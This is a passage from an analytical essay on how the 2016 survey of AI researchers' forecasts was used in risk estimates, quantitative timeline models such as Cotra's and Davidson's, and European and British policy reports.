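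Treating the researchers' 5% as the actual chance is much harder to defend. Nobody can check the calibration of forecasts about an event that has never happened, and training neural networks gives a person no practice at predicting what will happen to civilisation. The HLMI and FAOL questions had also shown that wording could move the dates a long way, but the team asked the outcome question in only one way, so the 2016 data can't show how much a different wording would have changed the 5%, if at all.

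If the chance of extinction really is 5%, few people would deny that it justifies large precautions. Wiblin compares such precautions to fire insurance, which people buy without being sure that their house will burn down. But buyers of fire insurance know roughly what the policy costs and what it pays, while safety research might cost a great deal and achieve nothing.

80,000 Hours handled this by scoring problems on scale, neglectedness (how little others are doing) and solvability. The survey's 5% bears only on scale, where it falls in the middle of the charity's own range of 1–10%. For solvability, Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1% of its size. For a world of 7.5 billion people, the expected gain from doing so is then

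7.5 billion × 0.05 × 0.01 = 3.75 million lives.

If the risk is a hundred times smaller, at 0.05%, the expected gain is still 37,500 lives, in a field that was expected to spend $9 million in 2017. On this arithmetic the work looks worthwhile at either level of risk, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the 5%. Wiblin's 1% matters just as much, and the survey provides almost no evidence about it. The closest question was about how hard Russell's problem was, and a third of respondents thought it harder than other problems in the field. Grace also noted that someone who thinks disaster is likely might oppose safety research because they think the situation is hopeless.

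Calculations like this should also make people uneasy, because multiplying a small probability by the population of the Earth makes almost any precaution seem worthwhile, even against an invented danger. Such an argument therefore needs an independent reason to take the danger seriously. Ord gives one by explaining, without relying on the survey, how an AI system with the wrong goals might take control.

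### Rebutting a dismissal and estimating a risk

Ord reports Etzioni's claim as being that the people actually working in AI were not concerned. Refuting it requires showing only that a good number of them are, whether or not their estimates are right, calibrated or consistent. The survey provides good evidence of this, even under a very harsh assumption about the people who didn't reply. About 355 researchers answered the outcome question, and half of them gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. If every other author contacted would have said zero, there would still be around 178 people out of 1,634, or 11% of everyone contacted, who saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, though one can argue about whether 11% is a fringe.

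Under the same assumption, the median would fall from 5% to zero, making the survey useless as an estimate of risk. The assumption is certainly too harsh, since the invitation did not mention risk and Grace reports that three quarters of those who agreed to take the survey reached the outcome question. But even a much milder bias, which would hardly matter to someone arguing with Etzioni, would matter to anyone who needs to know whether the true median is 5% or 2%.

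Grace has mostly preferred the modest use. She told New Scientist, speaking about a later round, that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was "much more telling than the exact percentage", a remark reprinted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*. AI Impacts had made a stronger claim in 2017, finding "broad support among ML researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". The premises did have support. As evidence for the conclusions, AI Impacts mentioned that a third of respondents considered Russell's problem at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field, but a third is too few to count as broad support.

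Ord also draws mostly modest conclusions from the survey. He writes that it "doesn't prove that the risks are real" and that concern about them is "not at all a fringe" position. He estimates the risk from unaligned AI over the next century at about one in ten, rather than simply adopting the survey's median.

Others did treat the survey as one risk estimate among several. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared its findings with a list of estimates that included Ord's, the one by Grace and colleagues, and one by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy. The commenter warned that most such estimates aren't directly comparable. Carlsmith's covers one type of scenario before 2070 and Ord's covers a hundred years, whereas the survey's 5% has no deadline and assumes that HLMI exists. Putting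 a deadline on it takes another number from the same survey:

P(HLMI by 2061, then an extremely bad outcome) ≈ 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%

This figure is rough because it mixes an aggregate forecast with a median and assumes that the danger is the same whenever HLMI arrives. Listing 5% beside Ord's 10% without this calculation makes the researchers look closer to Ord than they were.

80,000 Hours published a new profile in 2022, Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at around 10%. Hilton writes in his summary that this guess draws on other people's estimates, made by a variety of methods, and that some experts think the risk is as low as 0.5% while others put it far above 50%. With a range that wide, one more estimate of 5% would hardly move the guess. Hilton also reports that about 300 people were working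 directly on the problem, up from Wiblin's "fewer than 100". The charity still recommended the work as strongly as it could.

### Early and late dates

A forecast that gives HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 can support a case for urgency or for long-term planning, depending on which number an author picks. Dafoe's introduction cites the 10% chance, and Ord cites both in one sentence. Wiblin, working from older polls, had already combined the two arguments. He wrote that human-level AI had perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in 10 to 20 years, so it was worth starting work now in case it did. He added that the work would be worth starting even if human-level AI were at least 50 years away, because nobody knew how long the problem would take, and the solution might need a series of insights that built on one another. People could meanwhile build the institutions and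 community that later researchers would need.

People who are unsure whether advanced AI will arrive soon or in several decades can sensibly prepare for both. Ord writes that everyone at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI agreed to make "conservative assumptions" about progress, but half of them meant allowing for slow science and the other half meant allowing for the risk to begin early. He thinks much of the disagreement over AI risk comes from these different ideas of what is conservative.

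But if early and late dates both lead to the advice to start now, the advice can't depend much on the date. The date matters more for deciding what kind of work to do, and for that decision, the choice of survey question makes a large difference. The plain medians in this table come from respondents who named the years themselves.

| Question | Type of figure | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
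| HLMI | Aggregate forecast | 9 years | 45 years |
| HLMI | Plain median | 15 years | 40 years |
| FAOL | Aggregate forecast | 20 years | 122 years |
| FAOL | Plain median | 50 years | 90 years |

If "plausible" means a 10% chance, Ord's statement that experts consider AGI plausible within a decade holds only in the top row. His statement that they think it more likely than not within a century fails only for the aggregate forecast of FAOL. The case for urgency therefore depended heavily on one question and one way of averaging the answers, while the claim about the coming century would have held for almost any choice of question and method.

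Wiblin's career advice covered both possibilities. He told readers interested in policy to apply for top jobs as soon as possible, since some people advance very quickly, but he also suggested spending years in graduate study or government work to build credentials. For readers who could do only one, it mattered a good deal whether the 10% point was nine or fifty years away.

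## 2018 to 2023: the survey in quantitative timeline models

The survey put a 10% chance of advanced AI anywhere from nine to fifty years away, a range too wide to be a good basis for planning a career or a grant. Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to spend on AI risk and wanted better estimates. Around 2020, its staff began calculating dates for advanced AI from trends in computing and the history of technology. Economists and independent forecasters tried other methods.

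Several of these authors compared the survey's date of 2061 with their own results. None of the formulas described here uses that date as an input, although each could.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, which changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra treated computing power as the key bottleneck. This let her replace the question of when TAI will arrive with the more concrete question of when someone will be able to afford the computation needed to train it.

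Nobody knows how much computation that is, so Cotra took estimates from biology. One of her anchors is the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime, and another is all the computation evolution performed in producing that brain. Others start from the size of the brain or the genome. The estimates run from about 10²⁴ operations, at the low end of the lifetime anchor, to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could buy in each future year, using trends in hardware prices, algorithms and willingness to spend. In simplified form, the model is

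P(TAI by year t) = w₁P(R₁ ≤ C(t)) + w₂P(R₂ ≤ C(t)) + …

Here C(t) is the computation a developer can afford in year t, adjusted for better algorithms. R₁, R₂ and so on are the uncertain amounts of computation required under each anchor, and the w's are the weights Cotra gave the anchors. The weights add up to 90% because she kept 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

Her best guess was an 18% chance of TAI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2090, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum.

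The calculation does not use a survey date, but one could affect the weights, which Cotra chose by judgment. A modeller who knows that researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 might hesitate to choose weights that produce a date of 2030 or 2150. Nobody could detect that influence from the formula.

Cotra's report discusses the survey in a passage that her colleague Holden Karnofsky quotes in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*. She points out the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, and notes that respondents expected machines to automate AI research only around 2104, decades after HLMI. For Cotra, then, the survey was a cross-check with known faults. It could hardly have confirmed or refuted her median, because its two main dates are 77 years apart and her own plausible range covers fifty years.

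The two forecasts also concern different events. Cotra's model estimates when a large enough training run will become affordable, whereas the survey's respondents estimated when machines would meet the definition of HLMI.

### Davidson's prior

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson deliberately ignored almost everything that AI researchers know. He asked how likely AGI in the coming years should seem to someone who had been isolated since 1956, when the field began, and had learned only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human for no more money. This is a slightly easier target than HLMI because it leaves out physical work.

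He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of an event from its track record alone. After N failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(N + 2). With 64 years of failure behind it, AI research would have a 1 in 66 chance of producing AGI in the next year. The chance of failing in each of the 16 years to the end of 2036 is

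65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

which leaves 20% for AGI.

Davidson thinks this is far too high, because Laplace's rule assumes that researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their very first year. He replaces the 50% with a lower "first-trial probability", chosen by considering comparable cases, such as other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. If that probability is 1/X and his other preferred settings stay the same, the result works out to

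P(AGI by 2036) = 16 / (X + 79).

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's 20% again, and setting it to 300, Davidson's central value, gives 4%.

Someone could use the survey to choose X. The aggregate forecast for FAOL gave a 10% chance by 2036, which requires X to be 81. A value of 1/81 is a little more optimistic than the range Davidson favours, 1/1000 to 1/100, but below 1/50, which he finds it hard to justify exceeding. The forecast for HLMI was well above 20% by 2036, and the formula cannot give more than 20% for any X. Anyone who accepts both this version of the model and the HLMI forecast must think that researchers know something important that the person in isolation doesn't.

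Davidson calls his result a prior that people can update with other evidence, which could include a survey of people who work in the field. He also tries versions of the model in which a "trial" is a fixed percentage increase in researcher-years or computing power, both of which were growing fast. These give higher figures, up to 28% by 2036 under the most favourable assumptions. His weighted average across versions is 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

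Davidson does not use the survey as an input. But he writes that he sometimes used judgments about what probability of AGI would be reasonable to constrain his inputs, adjusting the judgments and the inputs in light of each other. An opinion about when AGI will arrive, whatever its source, could enter the model this way.

### Karnofsky's table

Karnofsky, then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, combined these results in a 2021 series of blog posts to forecast the arrival of what he called PASTA, AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He estimated a more than 10% chance of PASTA by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

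Karnofsky's *AI Timelines* lists the survey first in a table of the main sources. He reports that it implies a probability of about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. Grace and colleagues published none of these numbers directly. Their paper gives only the 10% and 50% points in words and shows the rest as a graph.

A simple curve through the two published points gives a rough check. Suppose the probability of HLMI within t years of 2016 is

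F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets how far away the event is and k sets whether its yearly chance rises or falls as time passes. The published points are F(9) = 0.1 and F(45) = 0.5. Rearranging gives

(9/λ)^k = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 and (45/λ)^k = −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693.

Dividing one equation by the other leaves 5^k ≈ 6.58, so k is about 1.17 and λ about 61.5. A k slightly above 1 means the chance of HLMI in any given year, if it hasn't already arrived, rises slowly. The same steps for FAOL, with 10% at 20 years and 50% at 122, give k of about 1.04 and λ of about 173. These curves are illustrations; Grace and colleagues used averaged gamma curves.

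| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own forecast | over 10% | about 50% | about 67% |
| Karnofsky's summary of the survey | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, reading the survey's graph | 25% | 49% | 69% |
| Illustrative curve, HLMI | 24% | 49% | 76% |
| Illustrative curve, FAOL | 10% | 21% | 37.5% |

Karnofsky's summary is therefore a fair account of the HLMI answers, though slightly low for 2036. The illustrative curve is too high for 2100 because it is a single smooth curve drawn through two earlier points, so it can't reflect the respondents who expected HLMI very late. Their answers hold down the average of everyone's curves after 2061.

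If that row used the FAOL answers instead, the survey would no longer match Karnofsky's forecast for 2060 or 2100. He notes in the table that "slightly differently phrased questions" drew much later estimates and that only a minority of respondents answered them. But Grace and colleagues assigned those respondents at random, so the smaller group makes the FAOL date less precise but not less representative.

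Karnofsky infers from the gap that the researchers "simply weren't thinking very hard". If so, the early date is as suspect as the late one, and he largely accepts this, calling the survey consistent with his view "though potentially not very informative". The question about automating AI research, which respondents expected to happen around 2104, might also have been a better match for PASTA, because an AI that could automate everything needed to speed up science would presumably have to do AI research. He mentions this result only in a footnote, in a passage quoted from Cotra.

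He needs the survey mainly to answer readers who suspect that experts disagree with him. He writes that his claims "do not contradict any particular expert consensus", and adds that his numbers aren't far from what AI researchers seem to predict. Compared with the FAOL date, his numbers would be far off, but his claim about consensus would still hold, because researchers whose answers differ by 77 years depending on the wording don't have a consensus to contradict.

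Karnofsky never says how much weight he gave each source, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* recommended that he explain this. Simple averages still show how much the survey could have mattered. Weighting his figures for the survey, Cotra's best guesses and Davidson's central estimates equally gives 15% by 2036 and 57% by 2100. Without the survey, the average falls to 13% and 50%. Replacing the survey figures with the FAOL curve gives 12% and 46%.

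All three versions support his "more than 10%" by 2036, the part of the forecast that matters most for deciding whether to act soon. None of them reaches two-thirds by 2100, so he was probably not averaging this way. He said he found Cotra's report the most informative forecast, and its 80% by 2100 would have raised his estimate.

### Eight per cent of the weight

In January 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a review of ten forecasts. Five came from explicit models, including Cotra's and Davidson's, and the other five were judgments by individuals or groups. The review used the 2022 round of ESPAI, whose median forecast was 2059, instead of the 2016 survey.

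Eight Epoch AI staff members rated how much they trusted each forecast. Among the five judgment-based forecasts, ESPAI received the lowest average weight, 0.08, with individual scores from 0.01 to 0.18. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters chosen for their record in prediction contests, received 0.40. The staff disagreed more about ESPAI than about the top-ranked forecasts. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because they had different opinions of its method, as ESPAI was the only forecast based on an opt-in survey.

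Epoch AI combined the judgments by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and taking a weighted geometric average. The combined probability for 2050 is 57%, compared with 59% when ESPAI is left out. The illustrative HLMI curve for 2016 gives 39% by 2050 and the 2022 round gives 40%, so the choice of round would make almost no difference. Using the FAOL curve, which gives 17%, would lower the combined probability only to 55%.

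This is the closest any of these works comes to using the questionnaire's dates as an input. The survey had a more lasting effect on the method. Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to the known points of each forecast to produce a full curve, and noted that AI Impacts had used the same procedure for the 2022 survey.

Work that borrowed the survey's method also had its problems. Epoch AI fitted a curve to Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored his statement about 2036, which was only that the chance was above 10%. The curve gave a 10% chance by 2024 and a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch AI warned readers that the curve would misrepresent some of his beliefs. This example is a good reason not to trust any fitted curve far from the points that the forecaster gave.

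### What interest rates suggest

Economists have tried to read dates from financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, begin with the observation that people who expect to be much richer in future, or dead, have little reason to save. Borrowers then have to offer higher interest to attract money. A standard version of the relationship is

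r = ρ + γg + δ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of death. Suppose that impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and nobody expects to die. Growth of 2% a year then implies a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the level at which the paper counts AI as transformative, implies 31%.

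In an earlier version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly underestimating it.

Chow and colleagues cite the 2016 survey as background in their 2023 paper. They give its 2061 date in the introduction, as a sign that "leading machine learning researchers" take fairly short timelines seriously, and again in the review of earlier forecasts, where they call the surveys "not too far off" from Cotra's estimates. They do not mention the survey's 2138 date in either passage. Their case for watching interest rates does not depend on either date.

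One could still use the survey to estimate how interest rates would change if investors agreed with the researchers. Suppose a bond bought in 2023 pays out in 2073, and that the payment is worth almost nothing to its owner once advanced AI exists, because the owner will be either extremely rich or dead. If the chance of AI by 2073 is F, the bond loses that fraction of its value, and its yearly yield has to rise by about −ln(1 − F)/50. The illustrative HLMI curve puts F at 60%, which adds 1.8 percentage points to the yearly yield. The FAOL curve puts it at 27%, which adds 0.6 points. Low long-term rates are therefore much harder to reconcile with the HLMI answers than with the FAOL answers.

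This crude calculation probably overstates the effect. Respondents were instructed to forecast feasibility and ignore adoption, but growth depends on companies using the machines. Investors could share the researchers' view of the technology and still expect ordinary growth for years after HLMI.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Every comparison so far has taken the survey's published dates as given, but Grace and colleagues had to make several choices to derive them from the raw answers. Tom Adamczewski (2024) tested how much these choices matter in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. He used the 2023 answers, so his dates don't apply to 2016, but both rounds used the same method of analysis.

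| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The choice of curve mattered least. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points that each respondent supplied. Some fits were terrible. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski traced the worst fits to the fitting rule, which treats an error of five percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 99%. When he replaced the gamma with a more flexible family of curves that matches all three points exactly, the aggregate forecast hardly changed, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

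The averaging rule matters more. Adamczewski used the median instead of the mean. A few people who are confident of early dates raise the mean in the near future, and a few who expect very late dates lower it for later years. The median is less affected by either group, so its curve starts lower, rises more steeply and later overtakes the mean. This is largely why the combined analysis has a later 20% date than the published HLMI forecast but an earlier 80% date.

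Neither rule is clearly right. Forecasting researchers often recommend the geometric mean of odds, which Epoch AI used, because it gives more weight to extreme predictions. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who say 1% and 10%. If the first changes their answer to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1%. He couldn't use the geometric mean on the survey because many of the fitted curves reach practically 0% or 100%, and a single such answer would determine the combined result. He described his confidence that the median was an improvement as "very low".

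Adamczewski's most consequential change is to combine HLMI and FAOL, which earlier analyses reported separately. He considers them two wordings of one question and gives the answers equal weight, which produces a 50% date of 2073, between 2047 and 2110. He also changes the averaging rule, so the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073 can't be attributed entirely to the merger. But combining the 2016 answers in the same way has a similar effect. An equal average of the two illustrative curves reaches 50% in about 2085, 24 years later than the most commonly cited date.

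Combining the questions makes sense only if respondents were forecasting the same thing, and only the HLMI question ruled out major disruption to science. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a LessWrong post, considers whether this difference could explain the later dates for full automation, but guesses that most respondents weren't thinking about disruption. If they were, the combined curve mixes two different forecasts. Adamczewski's best reply is that earlier analysts had already merged questions that respondents treated differently, by averaging the answers of people who gave years with those of people who gave probabilities.

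His other reason was practical, that publishing two dates makes it easier for readers to choose the one they like. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the paper on the 2023 round, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both HLMI and FAOL, and the rest gave neither. Chow and colleagues had also given only the HLMI date from the 2016 survey.

Adamczewski would prefer people not to quote a single year. He suggests saying that experts consider full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103, and he recommends showing how much they disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. For FAOL, respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so an average of 50% in those years would describe almost nobody's view.

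### When forecasts agree

By 2023 the forecast dates seemed to be converging. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in Karnofsky's forecast and 2050 in Cotra's. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, listed several of these dates beside the tournament's results, along with 2060 from a 2019 survey. Each new match could look like further confirmation.

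How much a match adds depends on whether the forecasts could have gone wrong separately. Suppose that n forecasts have errors of the same typical size and that any two of them have a correlation of c. Averaging them is then only as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent forecasts. With no correlation, five forecasts count as five. With a correlation of 0.8, they count as about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation between AI timelines, but there are several reasons to think it was high.

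*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the 2019 survey drew on authors from the same two conferences as the 2016 survey and recontacted some of the 2016 respondents, whose forecasts of HLMI had not changed significantly. This is useful evidence that the answers were stable, but asking the same community again couldn't reveal a mistake the whole community shared.

The modellers had also seen much of the evidence that the respondents had, above all the rapid progress of deep learning. Many of them also knew each other. Open Philanthropy had supported the 2016 survey before it employed Cotra to produce her report. Davidson thanks Grace, Cotra, Karnofsky and Ord for comments on his report, and Adamczewski checked its calculations and built its interactive tool. Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was "small, homogeneous and insular", but replied that Open Philanthropy had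 paid for outside reviews by machine learning researchers, neuroscientists and economists. Reviewers can find errors in a model, but their approval doesn't make it independent of the survey.

Cotra and Karnofsky knew the 2016 survey's results when they settled on their own numbers, but the survey's respondents could not have read Cotra's 2020 report. By the 2022 round, respondents could have read both the report and the 2016 results. Epoch AI's review includes sources that overlap. It counts Cotra's model among the models and Cotra's personal forecast among the judgments. It also gives separate weight to Karnofsky, who relied on Cotra's report and had consulted the 2016 survey. Epoch AI says that judgments of this kind may incorporate the models.

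In *Biological Anchors* (2022), Scott Alexander first counted it in Cotra's favour that she had reached about the same year as the survey and the users of Metaculus, a prediction website. He later considered an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who had cited Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median, which Alexander gives as 2052, was 32 years away when she published it. Alexander recognised that if one bias affected all the forecasters, their agreement would be very weak evidence. The joke fits the 2016 survey less well, since its two dates were 45 and 122 years away.

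The methods that relied least on AI researchers' opinions also produced the results furthest from them. Davidson's prior put the probability at only 13% by 2060, and long-term interest rates showed no sign of a transformation. In another survey that Chow and colleagues describe, the median was after 2070 for economists and before 2050 for AI researchers. A 2060 date from Davidson's method would have been a much more impressive match than Cotra's. As far as the published work shows, nobody abandoned a mid-century date because of these mismatches. Karnofsky concluded from Davidson's report that nobody should be very surprised if transformative AI comes soon, because the history of AI is short and investment is growing quickly.

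He may have been right not to move towards the later dates. Agreement between forecasts is more informative when they are independent, but independence doesn't make a forecast accurate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten retrospective, credits Cotra with anticipating the AI boom but finds that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", because most current estimates are earlier. On that view, the survey and the models that agreed with it gave dates that were too late, and Davidson's more independent estimate was later still.

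## 2017 to 2022: the survey in government and think-tank reports

Official documents made little use of the survey, although the survey team wanted policymakers to use its results. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues argue that adapting public policy requires better anticipation of advances in AI, and they expect their findings to "inform discussion amongst researchers and policymakers". Allan Dafoe's research agenda had already brought the numbers closer to that audience, and a government with no forecasting model of its own could have taken a date from the survey. The clearest official use is one paragraph of a study for the European Parliament. Other official reports took their view of general AI from an academic witness or a Pentagon primer, or named no source.

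### The known citations

Franke (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence diplomacy*, quoted the survey to members of the European Parliament in a discussion of artificial general intelligence. Besides her study, the only work outside the press that AI Impacts lists as citing the 2016 survey is *Four Battlegrounds* (2022), a book about AI and international power by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The list gives no page number or quotation, so it doesn't show which number he used or what he used it for. A citation in his commercially published book would show what a well-connected analyst had read, but not what any government had done.

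The list misses at least one think-tank report, a 2019 study of American attitudes to AI from Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. For its chapter *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), researchers asked the public how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years. They combined the answers using the 2016 survey's method so that they could compare them with the experts' forecasts. The public gave a 54% chance within ten years, whereas the experts in 2016 had given 10% within nine. The chapter notes that the 2016 definition was stricter, since the public was asked about machines that beat only the median human, at almost all economically relevant tasks. Zhang (2019), a primary researcher on the report, had also helped to run the 2016 survey, so the citation shows the survey's own team reusing its data and is not evidence that the survey had reached a new audience.

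| Document | Body and year | Taken from the survey | Accurate? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franke | European Parliament, 2021 | 50% chance of HLMI in 45 years | Yes, but dated to 2018 | Background on general AI |
| Franke | European Parliament, 2021 | "One in three" chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | No, the figure is Müller and Bostrom's | Long-term risk |
| Center for the Governance of AI | Research centre, 2019 | HLMI forecasts and the method of combining them | Yes, with a warning about the definition | Comparison with public opinion |

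None of these entries uses the FAOL date or the 5% figure.

Counting every item on AI Impacts' list would overstate the survey's use in government and think-tank reports. The list includes a 2022 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and a 2022 paper from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs. AI Impacts lists both for citing its work on the cost of computing and the computing power of the brain, not the survey. The list also notes that the OECD Forum reposted a 2017 BBC article on job automation that used the 120-year forecast. The FAOL date therefore reached readers through an intergovernmental body, but as journalism rather than an OECD finding.

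Grace keeps a separate list, which she describes as abridged, on her own website. It has 27 entries for the 2016 survey, while AI Impacts' list has 23. Grace includes every work on AI Impacts' list except Scharre's book.

Ecologists use a simple formula to estimate how many animals two separate searches have both missed, and it works for citations too. If the searches are independent, the total is roughly

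23 × 27 / 22 ≈ 28.

The two lists together contain exactly 28 different works, which would mean that nothing is missing from them. Yet Altmetric had counted 137 news stories about the paper by November 2017. The lists aren't independent, and one was probably based on the other, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are complete.

Counting citations of the survey properly would require searching the full text of reports by the OECD, the European Commission, defence ministries, and think tanks such as RAND, the Center for a New American Security and Harvard's Belfer Center. Only a handful of citations are known, but this is weak evidence that these bodies ignored the survey.

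### One paragraph for the European Parliament

The Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence requested Franke's study, and the Parliament published it in June 2021. Franke worked at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. A disclaimer in the study makes her solely responsible for its opinions, so the Parliament did not endorse her argument by publishing it.

Franke's main complaint is that the EU treats AI as an economic and regulatory matter and neglects its effect on the balance of power. She discusses six ways AI might change that balance, including competition between the United States and China and the growing power of private companies. She discusses general AI last, in about two pages.

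She cites the survey when explaining why general AI deserves any space at all. It "should not be discarded as belonging in the realm of science fiction", she writes, "as unlikely as it sounds". Her evidence is OpenAI's stated aim of building it and the survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks in 45 years. Like Ord in his reply to Etzioni, she uses the survey to show that people in the field take the possibility seriously. Almost any date within the lives of today's children would have served that purpose.

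Franke states the forecast correctly and includes the probability, which most of the 2017 headlines omitted. She dates the finding to 2018, when the journal version came out, so a reader who counts 45 years from then gets 2063 instead of 2061. She defines general AI as a system that can learn any intellectual task a human can. That definition is easier to meet than HLMI, so the survey's date is, if anything, too late for her purposes.

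Franke's omission of the 120-year estimate for automating all human jobs matters more than these slips. Her wording closely follows the sentence in the paper's abstract that gives this estimate, but she stops at the 45-year one. She had a reasonable ground for this, since her subject was what machines might be able to do, not employment. But it removed the abstract's only hint that researchers' answers varied enormously with the question. She also left out the 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. That was arguably the most relevant number in the paper for a committee thinking about the next few years of European policy, because a 50% chance in 45 years could seem too distant to need its attention.

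Franke next writes that another survey, with similar results, put the chance that this development turns out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Her footnote cites the paper by Grace and colleagues, but the figure and the wording come from Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, which she cites in the footnote for the 45-year figure. The two footnotes appear to be swapped.

The 2016 survey, which Franke's footnote cites, found medians of 10% for a bad outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, not one in three. The rough sum of these medians is only about half of Franke's figure, partly because Müller and Bostrom, the source of that figure, used means. The misplaced footnote therefore attributes the smaller survey's more alarming number to the larger and more representative survey. The two surveys also differed on timing, since Müller and Bostrom's 50% date was 2040, two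 decades earlier than the 2016 survey's 2061.

Only part of Franke's argument would change if she had written 122 years, or 15%. She warns that a system with badly chosen goals might destroy humanity in pursuing them, and that whoever controlled general AI might gain "unrivalled power". Both dangers would look more remote with a 50% date of 2138, although a small chance of either would still be worth discussing. The change would not affect her remaining concern, that a state might attack first if it believed a rival was close to general AI. Franke considers this the most likely of the dangers because rumours alone could cause it, whether or not anybody ever builds the technology.

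A forecast affects that danger only by changing what governments believe. A government that trusted the survey's 50% date would see little reason to strike in the 2020s. Wider knowledge of that date might therefore have reduced the danger, though the survey's 10% chance by 2025 could have increased it. Franke doesn't discuss how published forecasts might feed such fears, and nothing suggests that this survey did.

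The study opens with five key recommendations. Franke wants the EU to set up a European security commission on AI and a European research centre, work closely with the United States, keep promoting ethical and trustworthy AI, and encourage member states to publish strategies for military AI. None mentions general AI. Each follows from present-day concerns, such as the military use of existing systems and Europe's dependence on its allies, and none depends on the 2016 survey.

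The section on general AI also draws on work by people close to the survey. Its footnotes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni, and a paper Dafoe co-wrote on sharing the profits from advanced AI. She had read enough of this literature to know without the survey that experts were worried, but the survey's number helped her explain the worry to politicians in one sentence.

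### Reports that relied on other authorities

The British House of Lords was unusually well placed to use the survey. It appointed a committee on AI on 29 June 2017, a few weeks after the New Scientist article and Musk's reply to it. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses. Its report, *AI in the UK*, came out in April 2018.

The committee wrote that there had been "little to no progress" on general AI, citing written evidence from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. According to its summary, it had considered superintelligent machines but thought the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It gave no date and cited no survey of researchers to support this.

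The survey would not have settled the matter. Lack of progress so far is compatible with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and the committee could have supported its priorities by citing the 63% of respondents who rated Russell's problem as less valuable to work on than other problems in the field. But the committee would have found it harder to set superintelligence aside so briefly if it had also reported that the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

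The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, made a similar objection within days in a blog post, *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). The author complained about what the Lords had left out, asked sarcastically what sort of "fantasist" would fear superintelligent machines, and cited Stephen Hawking and the survey's 45-year estimate. This is a rare example from these years of someone using the survey to criticise an official position, though the Lords' report had already been published.

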